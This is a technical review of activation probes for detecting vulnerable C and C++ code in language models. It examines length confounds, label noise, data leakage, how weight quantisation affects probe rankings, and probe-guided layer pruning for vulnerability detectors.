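The highly correlated invented scores come close to the real results, even though the dataset, models and type of probe all differ from those of Melo and colleagues. At 60% accuracy, the share of pairs with both labels right must exceed the share with reversed labels by 20 points. Reversals are rarer than accuracy alone can explain because the probe gives the two versions of a function similar scores.

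Melo and colleagues obtained the 88% and the 0.648 in different ways, though the example treats them as properties of one score. They computed d from the full activations, but their classification probes used activations reduced to the 50 directions in which functions vary most, which retain 61.3% of the variance. A fix moves an activation only slightly, so the reduction could discard part of what separates the two versions. Yu and colleagues suspected such a loss in their own reduced probes. Keeping 100 directions changed AUROC by less than 0.01, which makes a large loss less likely but doesn't rule it out.

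A small non-linear probe with 64 hidden units did no better, peaking at 0.635 to 0.644. But it received already pooled activations, so it could not recover information lost in pooling. When Lbath and Amini replaced their attention pooling with a plain average, accuracy fell by 4.2 points. Pooling may therefore limit these probes more than linearity does.

### How much of the signal is added code?

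To test simpler explanations, Cichoń and Dmitruk trained probes on 1,000 pairs of C and C++ functions. They averaged the activations over each function's tokens and kept all pairs from a project in the same cross-validation fold. The paired win-rate was 80.5% for the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 and 81.6% for the 14-billion-parameter version. Across 67 models, it ranged from 76 to 83%, although the models' written verdicts differed far more. This similarity suggests that the probes rely on something simple enough for every model to represent.

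A rule that ignores the code and calls the shorter version vulnerable beat all of these probes. It was right for 87.5% of pairs by one figure in the paper and 91% by another. Cichoń and Dmitruk also trained a classifier on word frequencies, with more weight on rare words, which ranked 72.8% of pairs correctly. They then compared it with the probes on pairs whose lengths differed by different amounts:

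| Pairs | Number | Probes | Word frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lengths less than 5% apart | 564 | 72–83%, median 78% | 64% |
| Lengths 5–20% apart | 319 | 80–89% | 85% |
| Lengths more than 20% apart | 117 | about 85% | about 85% |
| Fix removed code (overlaps with the rows above) | 125 | 41–64%, median 55% | 45% |

Where the lengths nearly match, the median probe is 14 points better than word frequencies. Cichoń and Dmitruk conclude that the probes use content that length doesn't explain, but only for fixes that add code.

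The length-matched comparison is weaker than it looks, because it limits how much the two versions differ in length but doesn't balance which one is longer. The vulnerable version was longer in only 125 of the 1,000 pairs. Even if all 125 were among the 564 matched pairs, the fixed version would be longer in the other 439, or 78%. The rule that picks the shorter version as vulnerable would score at least 78% on the matched pairs, which is at least as good as the median probe. The paper's abstract gives length a score of 50% on these pairs, which doesn't fit the counts.

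The pairs in which the fix removed code are better evidence that the probes use more than length. A probe that measured only length would rank nearly all of them wrongly, yet the median probe ranked 55% correctly. This could mean that the probe has no useful information when a fix removes code, as Cichoń and Dmitruk believe, or that length shifts the score in the wrong direction and some other information offsets the shift.

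Their figures allow a rough estimate of how well the probe would do if length couldn't help. Its win-rate is 81.6% overall and 55% on fixes that remove code, so it must be about 85% on the rest. If half of all fixes removed code, the probe's win-rate would be about 70%, compared with about 61% for the word-frequency classifier and 50% for the length rule. The 70% estimate could easily be off by four or five points because it depends heavily on only 125 pairs. The probe was also trained mostly on fixes that add code, and one trained on a balanced set might do better.

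Cichoń and Dmitruk also looked for the added check itself using activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. They asked the oracles whether the code ended with a bounds check or a null check. The probability of "yes" was only 0.4 to 5.1 percentage points higher for the fixed version. This is only weak evidence against the added-check explanation, because the same oracles also failed to rank pairs by vulnerability, with win-rates of 43 to 52%.

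Cichoń and Dmitruk point out that two controls are still missing. One is a probe trained only on length-matched pairs, and the other is a probe on a network with random weights. If the second probe also ranked about 80% of pairs correctly, the signal would come from the text and the pooling, and training the model would have contributed little.

### One function with nothing to compare

The length rule ranks pairs better than any probe, but it can't classify a single function because it needs a second version for comparison. A probe that responds to added checks has a milder form of the same problem. A function that copies 8 bytes into a 16-byte buffer needs no bounds check, but the probe may classify it as vulnerable because it has none. The probe may also classify a function with five checks as safe when it lacks a necessary sixth. Choosing the right threshold would require knowing how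 many checks each function needs, which is most of the original problem.

In a collection of unrelated functions, the relationship between size and vulnerability can also be reversed. In *LLM-based Vulnerability Discovery through the Lens of Code Metrics*, Weissberg, Pirch and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on 23 simple counts, such as the numbers of loops, local variables and memory allocations. On PrimeVul, it reached an F1 of 20.3%, compared with 20.7% for the best of five fine-tuned language models. With only the number of local variables, the classifier reached over 90% of the F1 it reached with all 23 counts.

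A linear probe can easily pick up such properties. Weissberg and colleagues used linear regression to predict each count from the fine-tuned models' activations. The regression explained much of the variance in the number of nodes in a function's syntax tree, a good measure of the function's size: 91% for UniXcoder (125 million parameters) and 80% for CodeGen 2.5 (7 billion).

Weissberg and colleagues also tested whether the models' predictions depend on these properties, by replacing functions with versions from earlier and later commits. Changes in the counts explained 42% of the variance in how UniXcoder's predictions changed, but almost none for the two models with about 7 billion parameters. They suspect that the larger models use other simple features, since those models detected vulnerabilities no better. The result is still a reason not to assume that every large model relies on function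 size.

In PrimeVul, the larger counts mostly seem to go with a prediction of "vulnerable", but within a fix pair, the longer version is usually the safe one. A linear probe has one set of weights, so it can't treat size as a sign of danger in one setting and of safety in the other. This conflict may help explain an earlier result in *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection* (Risse and Böhme, 2023). Six detectors trained on an ordinary dataset could not distinguish vulnerable functions from their fixed versions, and detectors trained on fix pairs did not generalise to the ordinary dataset.

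The useful baseline for a probe that will classify functions one at a time is a classifier trained on size and word counts from the same functions. Only the probe's improvement over that classifier could be evidence that the activations contain something more specific.

### Wrong labels

Cichoń and Dmitruk cite an audit of vulnerability datasets that found 20 to 71% of labels inaccurate. When the mislabelled function is a harmless one that the security commit also changed, neither version has the flaw, so even a perfect vulnerability detector could only guess their order. The perfect detector's win-rate would be 90% if 20% of pairs were like this, and 64.5% if 71% were. A probe that recognised edits in general could score higher than that, so a very high win-rate on badly labelled pairs would be suspicious.

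One control is to use vulnerabilities that someone has triggered by running the program. Half of Cichoń and Dmitruk's 1,000 pairs come from such vulnerabilities. Comparing the probes' scores on the two halves would help show how much wrong labels affect the scores.

Reproducing a flaw doesn't guarantee that the labelled function contains the code that fails. *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (Risse, Liu and Böhme, 2024) cites a study in which the fix and the failing code were in different functions for about a quarter of vulnerabilities.

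### Overlap between training and test data

Exact duplicates are easy to remove, but near-copies from the same project often remain, and a probe can recognise them without detecting the vulnerability. A single vulnerability can also supply several pairs. PairVul-Linux, a collection of Linux kernel fixes, has 4,314 pairs from 2,073 vulnerabilities, so a random split would put related fixes in both the training and test sets. In *PatchCon*, Lu, Rostami Mazrae and Lagaisse (2026) therefore also tested their detector, a CodeBERT model fine-tuned to push the two versions of a function apart, on vulnerabilities absent from its training data. It remained the best of the models they retrained.

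Experiments with probes give some idea of how much the choice of split matters:

| Control | Change in score | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Keep both versions of a function in one fold | AUROC 0.055 higher with the last token, 0.016 higher with an average | Melo and colleagues |
| Keep each project in one fold | Accuracy 1.3–2.7 points lower | Lbath and Amini |
| Test on more recent code | Accuracy about 6 points lower | Lbath and Amini |
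| Choose layers using training folds only | Accuracy changes by less than 0.5 points | Lbath and Amini |

Keeping pairs together raises the score because a probe otherwise trains on a near-copy of the test function with the opposite label. Separating projects has a modest effect, so recognising a project's style explains little of Lbath and Amini's result. Melo and colleagues describe keeping pairs together but do not mention doing the same for projects, so their figures may be slightly high. The score drops more on recent code, which matters for anyone checking new functions, although Lbath and Amini only infer that the age of the code is the cause.

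### Flaws that depend on the calling code

Risse and colleagues inspected functions from the most widely used datasets and concluded that more than 90% could not be judged without seeing other code. One of their examples, from the machine-learning library TensorFlow Lite, divides a number by the parameter `num_splits`, which crashes the program if `num_splits` is zero. The function alone doesn't show whether that can happen, because every caller might check the value first.

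A simple classifier that used only word counts scored about as well as leading detectors. If a function doesn't contain enough information to decide its label, a high score must come from something that tends to occur with the label.

This objection applies much less to ranking pairs. Adding a check for zero makes the TensorFlow function at least as safe as before, whatever its callers do. The two versions can therefore be ranked even when neither can be classified alone. Missing context may be another reason why Melo and colleagues' models rank pairs so much better than they classify functions.

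The obvious remedy is to show the model the surrounding code. Lbath and Amini included the function's call sites, the signatures of the helper functions it calls, and a description of where attackers could supply input. Removing the repository context lowered accuracy by 1.0 point, and leaving only the function lowered it by 1.9 points, but neither drop was statistically significant. Lbath and Amini suggest that PrimeVul's short functions contain most of the signal, and they expect context to matter more for flaws that span several functions. But if Risse and colleagues are right about how often context decides the label, a probe that used context properly should have gained more from it. The probe may be relying on features of the function that tend to accompany flaws, or the added context may have lacked the facts that decide the label.

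### When both versions exist

Melo and colleagues accept that ranking pairs isn't the same as detecting vulnerabilities, but argue that it can still help in code review. A proposed change comes with the old and new versions of each function, so a tool could compare the model's activations on the two and flag a change that moves a function towards the vulnerable end of d. This wouldn't require a threshold that works for every function.

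This avoids the main weakness of classifying functions one at a time, but the probes were trained only on pairs from security fixes, while most changes that reviewers see add features, reorganise code or correct ordinary bugs. A change that introduces a flaw often adds code too. If a developer adds a branch that copies user input without checking its size, the function becomes longer, and a probe that associates added code with safety could score the change as an improvement.

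The evidence is stronger for a narrower use, catching changes that remove a protection. Reversing a fix pair produces such a change, and d would flag 87 to 88% of the reversed pairs. *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* gives a lower figure of 61 to 67% for Python flaws of types absent from training. A realistic test would also include ordinary changes from the same projects, to measure how many false alarms the probe raises.

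A newly written function has no earlier version to compare it with. A tool could instead compare several candidate functions written for the same task, but these would differ by far more than one fix, so their scores would be less correlated. In the invented example above, lowering the correlation from 0.90 to 0.50 reduces the win-rate from 88% to 70%.

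## Does the signal survive quantisation?

None of the vulnerability-probe studies described so far compares the same model at several bit widths. Wiryadi kept every model at 16 bits. Ibanez-Lissen and colleagues quantised their vulnerability detectors, but their probes predict code complexity. Lbath and Amini ran an attention probe on two formats of one model, but both held identical weight values. Any estimate of how quantisation affects a linear vulnerability probe therefore rests on indirect evidence: how rounding errors propagate to the probe's score, how probes for other properties behave, and how accurate fine-tuned detectors remain at 8 and 4 bits.

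### How a rounding error reaches the score

Rounding the weights adds an error e to an activation, which moves the score of a probe fitted to the original model by w·e. For a fix pair with original activations v and f and errors e_v and e_f, the gap between the two scores becomes

w·(v − f) + w·(e_v − e_f)

Quantisation reverses the order of a pair's scores when the difference between the two errors, measured along w, is larger than the original gap and opposite in sign. Suppose the vulnerable version originally scored 0.50 higher than the fixed version. If quantisation adds 0.80 to both scores, the gap is still 0.50. If it adds 0.10 to the vulnerable version's score and 0.70 to the fixed version's, the fixed version scores 0.10 higher and the probe gets the pair wrong, even though both errors are smaller than 0.80.

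The two versions of a function share most of their tokens, so their quantisation errors should be similar. In a left-to-right model, the activations before the edit stay identical after quantisation. This helps preserve the order of the pair, but the shared text also makes the original gap small. Whether the order survives depends on the difference between the two errors relative to that gap, which none of these studies measures for vulnerable code.

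*The Undetected Damage of Quantization on Retrieval and How to Fix It* (2026) studies a similar problem in search, where a model turns documents into vectors and returns those that best match a query. Rounding can reorder two close candidates, just as it can a fix pair. A quantity called the separation ratio predicted how often quantisation changed the results. With 8-bit activations, its rank correlation with the rate of change was −0.90 across 168 configurations with 4-bit weights and −0.93 across 165 with 8-bit weights. A similar ratio might predict which fix pairs a quantised model will reorder.

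### How much error a probe could tolerate

The invented scores that reconciled a paired win-rate of 88% with an AUROC of 0.648 can also show the effect of random error. Scores in that example have a standard deviation of 10 points, vulnerable versions average 5.4 points more than fixed ones, and the difference within a pair has a standard deviation of 4.6 points. Suppose quantisation adds an unrelated error to this difference with a standard deviation of 3 points, or 0.3 standard deviations of the scores. The differences then vary by √(4.6² + 3²) = 5.5 points, and

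paired win-rate = Φ(5.4/5.5) ≈ 84%

AUROC falls only to 0.645 because it mostly compares unrelated functions, whose scores already vary so much that a little more variation has little effect. The table assumes that the errors of the two versions are independent and equally large.

| Error in the pair difference (standard deviations of the scores) | Paired win-rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 0.648 |
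| 0.1 | 87% | 0.648 |
| 0.3 | 84% | 0.645 |
| 0.5 | 79% | 0.640 |
| 1.0 | 69% | 0.622 |

An evaluation that reported only AUROC could miss most of the damage to pair ranking. The drop in the win-rate also understates how many pairs change order. With an error of 0.3, about 7.5% of pairs lose their correct order and about 3% gain it, so roughly 11% change, but the win-rate falls by only about 4 points.

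The 0.3 is only an example, but a short calculation shows roughly how errors at 8 and 4 bits compare. In a group of 128 weights from a normal distribution, the largest is typically about 2.8 standard deviations from zero. With 4-bit integers, the scale is then 2.8/7 = 0.40 standard deviations, and simple rounding gives a typical error of 0.40/√12, or about 12% of a typical weight. With 8-bit integers, the error is about 0.6%. If the errors are unrelated to the layer's inputs, the layer's output is off by about the same percentage. So if 4-bit rounding produced an error of 0.3 in the example above, 8-bit rounding would produce one of about 0.02, and the win-rate would stay at 88%.

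Real methods can do better than this. Two common ones, GPTQ and AWQ, use sample text to choose a rounding that changes each layer's outputs less. But some "8-bit" models also round their activations, which can matter more than rounding the weights. In the retrieval experiments, 8-bit activations caused about as much disturbance as 4-bit weights and much more than 8-bit weights. The number of bits per weight is therefore not enough to determine how much quantisation disturbs a probe's input.

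### Keeping the old probe or training a new one

An engineer who quantises a model can keep the probe trained on the original model or train a new one on the quantised activations. The original probe works only if its direction w still separates vulnerable from safe code. A retrained probe can use a new direction, so it tests whether the quantised activations still contain any usable signal. If the original probe fails and the retrained one succeeds, the signal has survived quantisation but its direction has changed.

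One can also keep w and reset only the constant b. If quantisation shifted every function's activation by the same amount, every score would change equally. The paired win-rate and AUROC would stay the same, but a threshold chosen on the original model could flag far too many functions or far too few. Resetting b would correct this completely.

*Anosognosia in LLMs* (Izawa, Minegishi and Yamakata, 2026) provides evidence that part of the quantisation error is consistent. The researchers gave the same 3,000 prompts to the 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit versions of each of four models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, then trained a linear classifier to identify the version from an activation. At the embedding layer, which GPTQ had left unquantised, the classifier did no better than guessing (33%). Immediately after the first quantised layer, its accuracy on the last token rose to nearly 100%, where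 it stayed through the middle layers, and it remained above 80% in the final third. With activations averaged over the prompt, accuracy was mostly 70 to 90%.

The linear classifier in Izawa and colleagues' study recognised 8-bit activations almost perfectly, even though 8-bit rounding is small. It could not have done this if rounding pushed each prompt's activation in an unrelated direction. Rescaling all activations to the same length made no difference, so activations at different bit widths differ mainly in direction. If part of this shift lies along the probe's weight vector w, a probe carried over to another bit width will have the wrong threshold. The study did not measure that overlap, because its subject was whether models can report their own bit width. The classifier's accuracy also doesn't measure how much damage rounding does, since even a tiny shift can be detected if it is consistent.

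The generated text contained hardly any trace of the bit width. When Izawa and colleagues fed responses from all three versions into the 16-bit model, a classifier trained on that model's activations identified which version had written a response just under 40% of the time. This somewhat supports the concern that compression could change the activations a probe reads without noticeably changing the model's output.

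The shift also depends on the quantisation method and its settings. Izawa and colleagues trained a small set of extra weights that let the models correctly report their own bit width. These weights stopped working with other quantisation methods, and even with GPTQ at a different group size. A vulnerability probe retrained or recalibrated for one 4-bit version of a model may therefore not suit another.

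### What happens to probes for other properties

*Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) is the most careful test of carried-over probes, but it covers 16-bit and 32-bit number formats, not low-bit weights. Khatri trained 768 linear and non-linear probes on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 3 4B to recognise either positive film reviews or spam messages. Khatri trained each probe on activations in one format, then applied it to activations in the others. Khatri also varied the batch size, the number of inputs the GPU processes together, because this affects rounding too.

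On activations from the prompt, accuracy never changed by more than 0.47 percentage points, and only about one verdict in 1,300 changed. Changing the batch size in bfloat16, the coarser of the two 16-bit formats, moved activations by about 1% of their length. Later layers were only 1.6 times noisier than an early one. The error was largest in roughly the directions in which the activations vary most, so it didn't avoid the directions that matter for probing.

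The results differed for activations from text that the model generated, where 2.8% of verdicts had changed by the twentieth token. The probes still worked as before, but rounding had sometimes changed a token, and the model then continued with different text. Where the recorded tokens matched, at most 0.15% of verdicts changed, compared with 12.9% where they differed. A fair test of quantisation therefore has to give every version of a model the same code, so that changes in the code are not confused with changes in the probe's accuracy.

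Khatri also found that 2.76% of verdicts changed at the twentieth token, but accuracy changed by only 0.31 points because newly correct verdicts largely offset newly incorrect ones. AUROC changed by at most 0.05 points. With real probes, as with the invented scores, many individual verdicts can change while the summary figures barely do.

These findings are reassuring for 8-bit weights, whose rounding error is of a similar order to the 1% that Khatri measured. They are much weaker evidence about 4-bit weights, for which simple rounding gives an error of about 12% in each layer's output. The tasks are also easier than detecting vulnerabilities, with accuracies of 74 to 87% for film reviews and 91 to 99% for spam. Khatri expects safety probes on harder data to be more sensitive, and names quantised weights as a next step. Fix pairs are particularly demanding because their activations are so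 close together. Even the 1% error changed some of the examples' ten nearest neighbours, with an overlap of 0.95 between the lists before and after.

There is evidence that newly trained probes can work on models with 4-bit weights, but no measurement of how much performance they lose to quantisation. Aiersilan (2026), in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, trained linear probes to separate true from false answers. The three models had 7 to 8 billion parameters and used NF4, a 4-bit format suited to normally distributed weights. Across four datasets, probes on the best layer of each model had AUROCs between 0.904 and 1.000.

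These scores are probably somewhat too high. Each dataset had at most 400 items, which leaves about 80 for testing, and Aiersilan picked the best layer by its score on those same test items. The split balanced true and false answers but apparently didn't keep answers to the same question together. One dataset was built from only 78 facts, so the same facts could easily appear in both training and test data. A larger problem is that Aiersilan ran no 16-bit version, so the AUROC of 0.91 at 4 bits could be the same as at 16 bits or noticeably worse. The experiment does show that a linear probe can still find a clear signal after 4-bit rounding, although the signal for vulnerability is weaker.

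In *Quantized but Deceptive?*, Fu, Long and colleagues (2025) probed each layer of original and quantised models for how they represent truth. They conclude that quantised models keep internal representations of true and false statements much like those of the originals, even when a misleading prompt makes them give false answers. In *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, Singh and Sajjad (2025) examined individual neurons at 8 and 4 bits and found no drastic change. For example, about the same number of neurons stayed close to zero across a dataset. But such counts describe the whole network, so they could stay constant even if rounding error erased a small difference along one direction, such as the effect of a missing bounds check.

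### Four bits can mean very different things

Tests of quantised models' output consistently show that 8 bits are usually safe and that results at 4 bits depend on the method. In *Bridging the Gap Between Promise and Performance for Microscaling FP4 Quantization* (2025), a model kept 99.5 to 99.7% of its average score on four general benchmarks at 8 bits. With simple rounding, it kept 94.8% in one 4-bit format and 88.1% in another. Losses on individual tasks can be larger than the average loss. In the second 4-bit format, accuracy on school arithmetic problems fell from 85.1% to 69.5%.

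Fu and colleagues asked Qwen2.5 14B to judge whether statements joined by "and" were true. It was right 91.8% of the time at 16 bits and 93.4% at 4 bits with GPTQ, but only 73.7% at 4 bits with AWQ. On simple statements, the AWQ model's accuracy fell by just two points. A test of one 4-bit method on one task therefore does not reliably predict results for other methods or tasks.

Fluent output is also a poor guide to what quantisation has changed. *Audit at the Precision You Deploy* (2026) examines a preference that a model picked up indirectly during training. Rounding to 8 bits changed nothing, but at 4 bits the preference shifted while the model remained fluent. At 3 bits even the original model's answers got worse, and 2 bits broke it. The experiment measures the model's behaviour, not its activations, but it is a case in which 4-bit rounding altered something specific that an ordinary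 check of the model's writing would not have revealed.

Quantising only the output layer, which computes the logits, can change the text a model writes without changing any of the activations that a probe reads for a given input. The audit therefore quantised the output layer and the other layers separately to find out where the change in behaviour came from. Without such a separation, a drop in benchmark accuracy does not imply that a probe will do worse.

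### Vulnerability detectors at 8 and 4 bits

Ibanez-Lissen and colleagues provide the most relevant figures on vulnerability detection itself. They fine-tuned BERT, an older text model, and Gemma, a generative model with about 2.5 billion parameters, to name the type of flaw in a C or C++ function or report that it has none. They quantised each fine-tuned model with all its layers and again after removing the upper ones. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points. Judging by the file sizes, the original Gemma used 16 bits per weight and the original BERT used 32.

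| Detector and dataset | Original accuracy | 8 bits | 4 bits | 8 bits, pruned | 4 bits, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, DiverseVul | 73.4% | −1.00 | −18.78 | −1.30 | −1.20 |
| Gemma, PrimeVul | 88.1% | −0.17 | −22.38 | −1.00 | −4.10 |
| Gemma, Big-Vul | 77.0% | −0.05 | −10.05 | +2.05 | +1.25 |
| BERT, DiverseVul | 78.2% | −0.32 | −0.89 | −0.59 | −1.70 |
| BERT, PrimeVul | 86.1% | 0.00 | −0.14 | −0.50 | −1.00 |
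| BERT, Big-Vul | 82.4% | −0.26 | −0.95 | −0.64 | −0.84 |

At 8 bits, no detector lost more than 1.3 points. At 4 bits, BERT lost less than a point with all its layers in place, but Gemma lost 10 to 22 points. Removing 13 of Gemma's 18 layers before quantising it to 4 bits nearly eliminated the loss.

The paper recommends against using the unpruned 4-bit Gemma but gives no reason for the drop. Rounding errors may build up more over its 18 layers than over the pruned model's five. Depth can't be the whole explanation, though, because quantisation hardly affected BERT, which has 24 layers. Gemma may also contain a few very large weights or activations that make rounding more damaging, and these may be mostly in the layers that pruning removes. Khatri found that activations in Gemma 3 4B, a later model from the same family, exceeded the largest number that one of the 16-bit formats can hold.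 That is a reason to check the older Gemma for extreme values, but it isn't evidence that they caused the drop.

At 4 bits, Gemma's recall on PrimeVul fell by 30.9 points, about twice the 15.4-point drop in precision. This can happen when a detector starts assigning most functions to a few flaw types. Recall for the other types collapses, while the few functions still assigned to them are mostly labelled correctly. A consistent shift in the activations could produce this pattern, and adjusting the detector's thresholds might then recover some of the loss. The paper doesn't break down the errors for this configuration, so this explanation remains untested there.

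The paper prints a breakdown for a pruned and quantised Gemma that doesn't match the table. The caption names DiverseVul, but the breakdown includes two flaw types, CWE-79 and CWE-269, that were not drawn from that dataset. CWE-269 came only from Big-Vul. The detector labelled 4,331 of the 6,999 functions in the breakdown correctly, or 62%, whereas the reported accuracy of pruned and quantised Gemma on Big-Vul is 78 to 79%. The breakdown may come from a different run or setting, but the discrepancy is larger than most of the effects in the table, so the claim that pruning protects Gemma from 4-bit rounding needs confirmation.

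On the simpler task of deciding whether a function is vulnerable at all, a small loss of F1 gives almost no information about whether quantisation harmed the detector. Unpruned Gemma lost only 0.4 to 2.2 points at 4 bits, but the data contained about ten vulnerable functions for every safe one, so a detector that flagged everything would have an F1 of about 95%. The original Gemma had 95.9% on DiverseVul, where it wrongly flagged 455 of 1,000 safe functions.

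Even without these problems, the results would not transfer directly to probes. Fine-tuning adapts all of a model's weights to the task and may leave wider margins between classes than a probe finds in a general model. A fine-tuned detector also uses the last layer, which is affected by rounding errors from all the layers before it, whereas a probe can use an earlier layer. Ibanez-Lissen and colleagues report no probe trained on quantised activations, which would have helped to connect the detector results to probes.

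Lbath and Amini ran a vulnerability probe on GLM-5.3-Flash in FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format, and again after converting the model to bfloat16. Cross-validation accuracy was 65.9% in FP8 and 66.2% in bfloat16, a net difference of about 26 functions out of 8,500. But the conversion kept every weight at its FP8 value, so any information lost in the original rounding to 8 bits was missing from both runs. The comparison therefore tests only differences in how the computer carries out the calculation, which may include rounding the activations. It also uses an attention probe and measures accuracy on single functions, so it does not show how quantisation affects a linear probe's ranking of close pairs.

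### The missing experiment

A direct test would quantise a few models that already have 16-bit results, such as Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, to 8, 4 and 3 bits. It should include at least two quantisation methods at 4 bits, because methods can differ a lot, and one 8-bit version that also rounds the activations. Every version would receive the same functions and prompt.

For each version, the researcher would compare the original probe, the original probe with a new threshold, and a newly trained probe. The layer, pooling and penalty on large weights should stay the same as at 16 bits, because choosing the best combination again for each version would add differences partly due to chance. A second comparison could allow a new layer, since an engineer might well choose one in practice. Cross-validation would let every fix pair serve once as a test pair, and all pairs from one project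 should be in the same fold.

A newly trained probe would rank some pairs differently even if quantisation had no effect on the signal, because small changes in the training data change w. A researcher can estimate the size of this effect by training several 16-bit probes on different samples of the training projects and counting how often they rank a pair differently. Khatri trained each probe only once, so the experiment has no such baseline.

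The audit of learned preferences suggests a further control, which is to reverse the sign of the rounding errors or shuffle them, changing their pattern but not their size. This could be tested on a vulnerability probe carried over to the quantised model. If shuffled errors harmed the probe as much as the real ones, the size of the errors would be the problem. If the real errors did more harm, the particular direction of the shift would matter, and recalibration would be more likely to help.

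Much of a probe's success on C and C++ pairs may come from detecting that fixes add code, and this broad signal could easily survive rounding that destroys a finer one. The overall win-rate of a 4-bit probe could then stay near 80% even if the probe lost whatever it had detected about the flaw itself. The experiment should therefore report results separately for fixes that add code and fixes that remove it. It should also include a simple classifier based on size and word counts, which quantisation can't affect because it uses only the text.

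The number of pairs needed depends on the net drop d that the experiment should detect and on the share p of pairs whose outcome changes in either direction. For a McNemar test at the usual 5% significance level, with an 80% chance of detecting a real drop, the approximate number is

n = (1.96√p + 0.84√(p − d²))² / d²

If 10% of pairs change outcome, detecting a 3-point drop takes about 870 pairs, of which about 57 would go from right to wrong and 30 from wrong to right. The table rounds up to the next ten.

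| Net drop in win-rate | 5% of pairs change | 10% change | 15% change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 980 | 1,960 | 2,950 |
| 3 points | 440 | 870 | 1,310 |
| 5 points | 160 | 320 | 470 |

Testing every bit width on the same pairs greatly reduces the number of pairs needed. With separate sets, distinguishing a win rate of 88% from one of 85% would take about 2,000 pairs per bit width.

Existing datasets are large enough for the overall comparison. Cichoń and Dmitruk used 1,000 pairs, DeltaSecommits has 1,618, and the version of PrimeVul that Lbath and Amini used has 4,704 across its three parts. Wiryadi's 147 pairs from PatchEval are too few to reliably detect a drop smaller than about 7 points if 10% of pairs changed. Pairs from the same project are not fully independent, so the number of pairs needed is somewhat higher, and the margin of error should be calculated by resampling whole projects.

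Fixes that remove code are much rarer, making up 125 of Cichoń and Dmitruk's 1,000 pairs. That is enough to detect a drop of about 8 points. At the same share, a dataset would need nearly 7,000 pairs to include 870 of them, more than any of these datasets contains.

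## Can probes show which layers a vulnerability detector can lose?

Removing a model's upper layers doesn't change the activations below them, so an engineer can probe the original model to decide where to cut. Training a small probe at each layer takes much less computation than fine-tuning a shortened model for every possible cut. Ibanez-Lissen and colleagues built LPASS on this idea and used it to shorten BERT and Gemma before fine-tuning them as vulnerability detectors. LPASS trains its probes to predict how complicated a function is rather than whether it is vulnerable, then keeps the layers up to and including the one whose probe performs best.

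In LPASS, the fine-tuned model classifies vulnerabilities, and the probes are used only before fine-tuning. Wiryadi's later paper, *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses*, blurs this distinction by describing LPASS as applying linear probes to the activations of compressed models to classify vulnerabilities.

### Two measures of complexity

Cyclomatic complexity, which Thomas McCabe proposed in 1976, counts the independent paths through a function. To compute it, draw the function as a graph in which each node is a piece of code that runs without branching and each edge is a possible step from one piece to the next. For E edges and N nodes,

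M = E − N + 2

The invented C function below copies text until it reaches the end of a line.

```c
void copy_line(char *dst, const char *src, int n) {
    for (int i = 0; i <= n; i++) {
        if (src[i] == '\n')
            return;
        dst[i] = src[i];
    }
}
```

Its graph has five nodes: setting `i` to zero, the loop test, the newline test, the copy (with the increase of `i`), and the exit. Of its six edges, one leads from the start to the loop test, two leave the loop test, two leave the newline test, and one returns from the copy to the loop test. The complexity is therefore 6 − 5 + 2 = 3. It is quicker to count the decisions, here the loop and the `if`, and add one, which gives the same number.

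If `dst` has room for n characters, this function is vulnerable, because the loop can run n + 1 times and write past the end of the buffer. Changing `<=` to `<` fixes it and leaves the cyclomatic complexity at 3. Fixing it instead with a new check that n is not too large would raise the complexity to 4. A probe that predicted complexity perfectly would give the first fix the same score as the vulnerable version and the second fix a higher one.

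Halstead difficulty, from the 1970s work of Maurice Halstead, depends on the symbols in the code. Operators are symbols that do something, such as `=` or a function call, and operands are the variables and constants they act on. The formula is

D = (n₁/2) × (N₂/n₂)

where n₁ is the number of different operators, n₂ the number of different operands, and N₂ the total number of operands, repeats included. The statement `dst[i] = src[i]` has two different operators (indexing and assignment) and four operands, three of them different, so D = 1 × 4/3 = 1.33. Code is more difficult on this measure when it uses many kinds of operator and keeps returning to the same variables. Changing `<=` to `<` swaps one operator for another, so D stays the same too. In `html_content`, the fix adds the operator `escape`, which raises the difficulty slightly while cyclomatic complexity stays at 2.

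Such measures may still be useful, because Weissberg and colleagues found that simple code metrics alone can nearly match fine-tuned language models on PrimeVul. If existing detectors rely on this kind of information, a layer where complexity is easy to read may be a good place to attach a detector. But removing the later layers could also discard any finer information about flaws without lowering the detector's score much. BIFOLD, the Berlin institute behind the study, quotes Lukas Pirch, one of the researchers, as saying that metrics can indicate a possible vulnerability but can't prove one.

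### From layer accuracies to a cut

The researcher takes a model not yet fine-tuned for the task and trains probes on every layer's activations to predict the two complexity measures.

Suppose the complexity values fall into a few classes, such as low, medium and high. The usual way to train a classifier on them is to minimise the cross-entropy loss,

loss = −(1/n) Σ log pᵢ(yᵢ)

where n is the number of functions and pᵢ(yᵢ) is the probability that the probe gives to the correct class of function i. A function whose correct class gets a probability of 0.70 adds 0.36 to the sum, and one whose correct class gets only 0.10 adds 2.30. After training, each layer l has an accuracy A_l on functions held out of training, and the cut-off layer is

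c = the layer l with the highest A_l

For a model with L layers, the share removed is 1 − c/L. The accuracies below are invented, for a model with six layers.

| Layer | Cyclomatic complexity | Halstead difficulty | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 40% | 46% |
| 2 | 61% | 47% | 54% |
| 3 | 68% | 52% | 60% |
| 4 | 70% | 56% | 63% |
| 5 | 71% | 53% | 62% |
| 6 | 66% | 48% | 57% |

Cyclomatic complexity peaks at layer 5 and Halstead difficulty at layer 4. Averaging the two gives c = 4, which removes a third of the model. But with 1,000 test functions, each accuracy has a margin of error of about three points, so another sample could easily put the peak at layer 5. An engineer who mainly wants a small model might prefer layer 3, the earliest layer within three points of the peak, because it removes half the model.

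The type of probe can also move the peak. The probes that Ibanez-Lissen and colleagues call linear are small networks with several layers, which may do well on the model's early layers where a weighted sum would fail. A strictly linear probe might peak later, so the shortened model would keep more layers. Yu and colleagues found no clear benefit from non-linear probes for detecting vulnerable code, but that finding may not hold for complexity, which depends on counting things across a whole function.

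### What the shortened models could do

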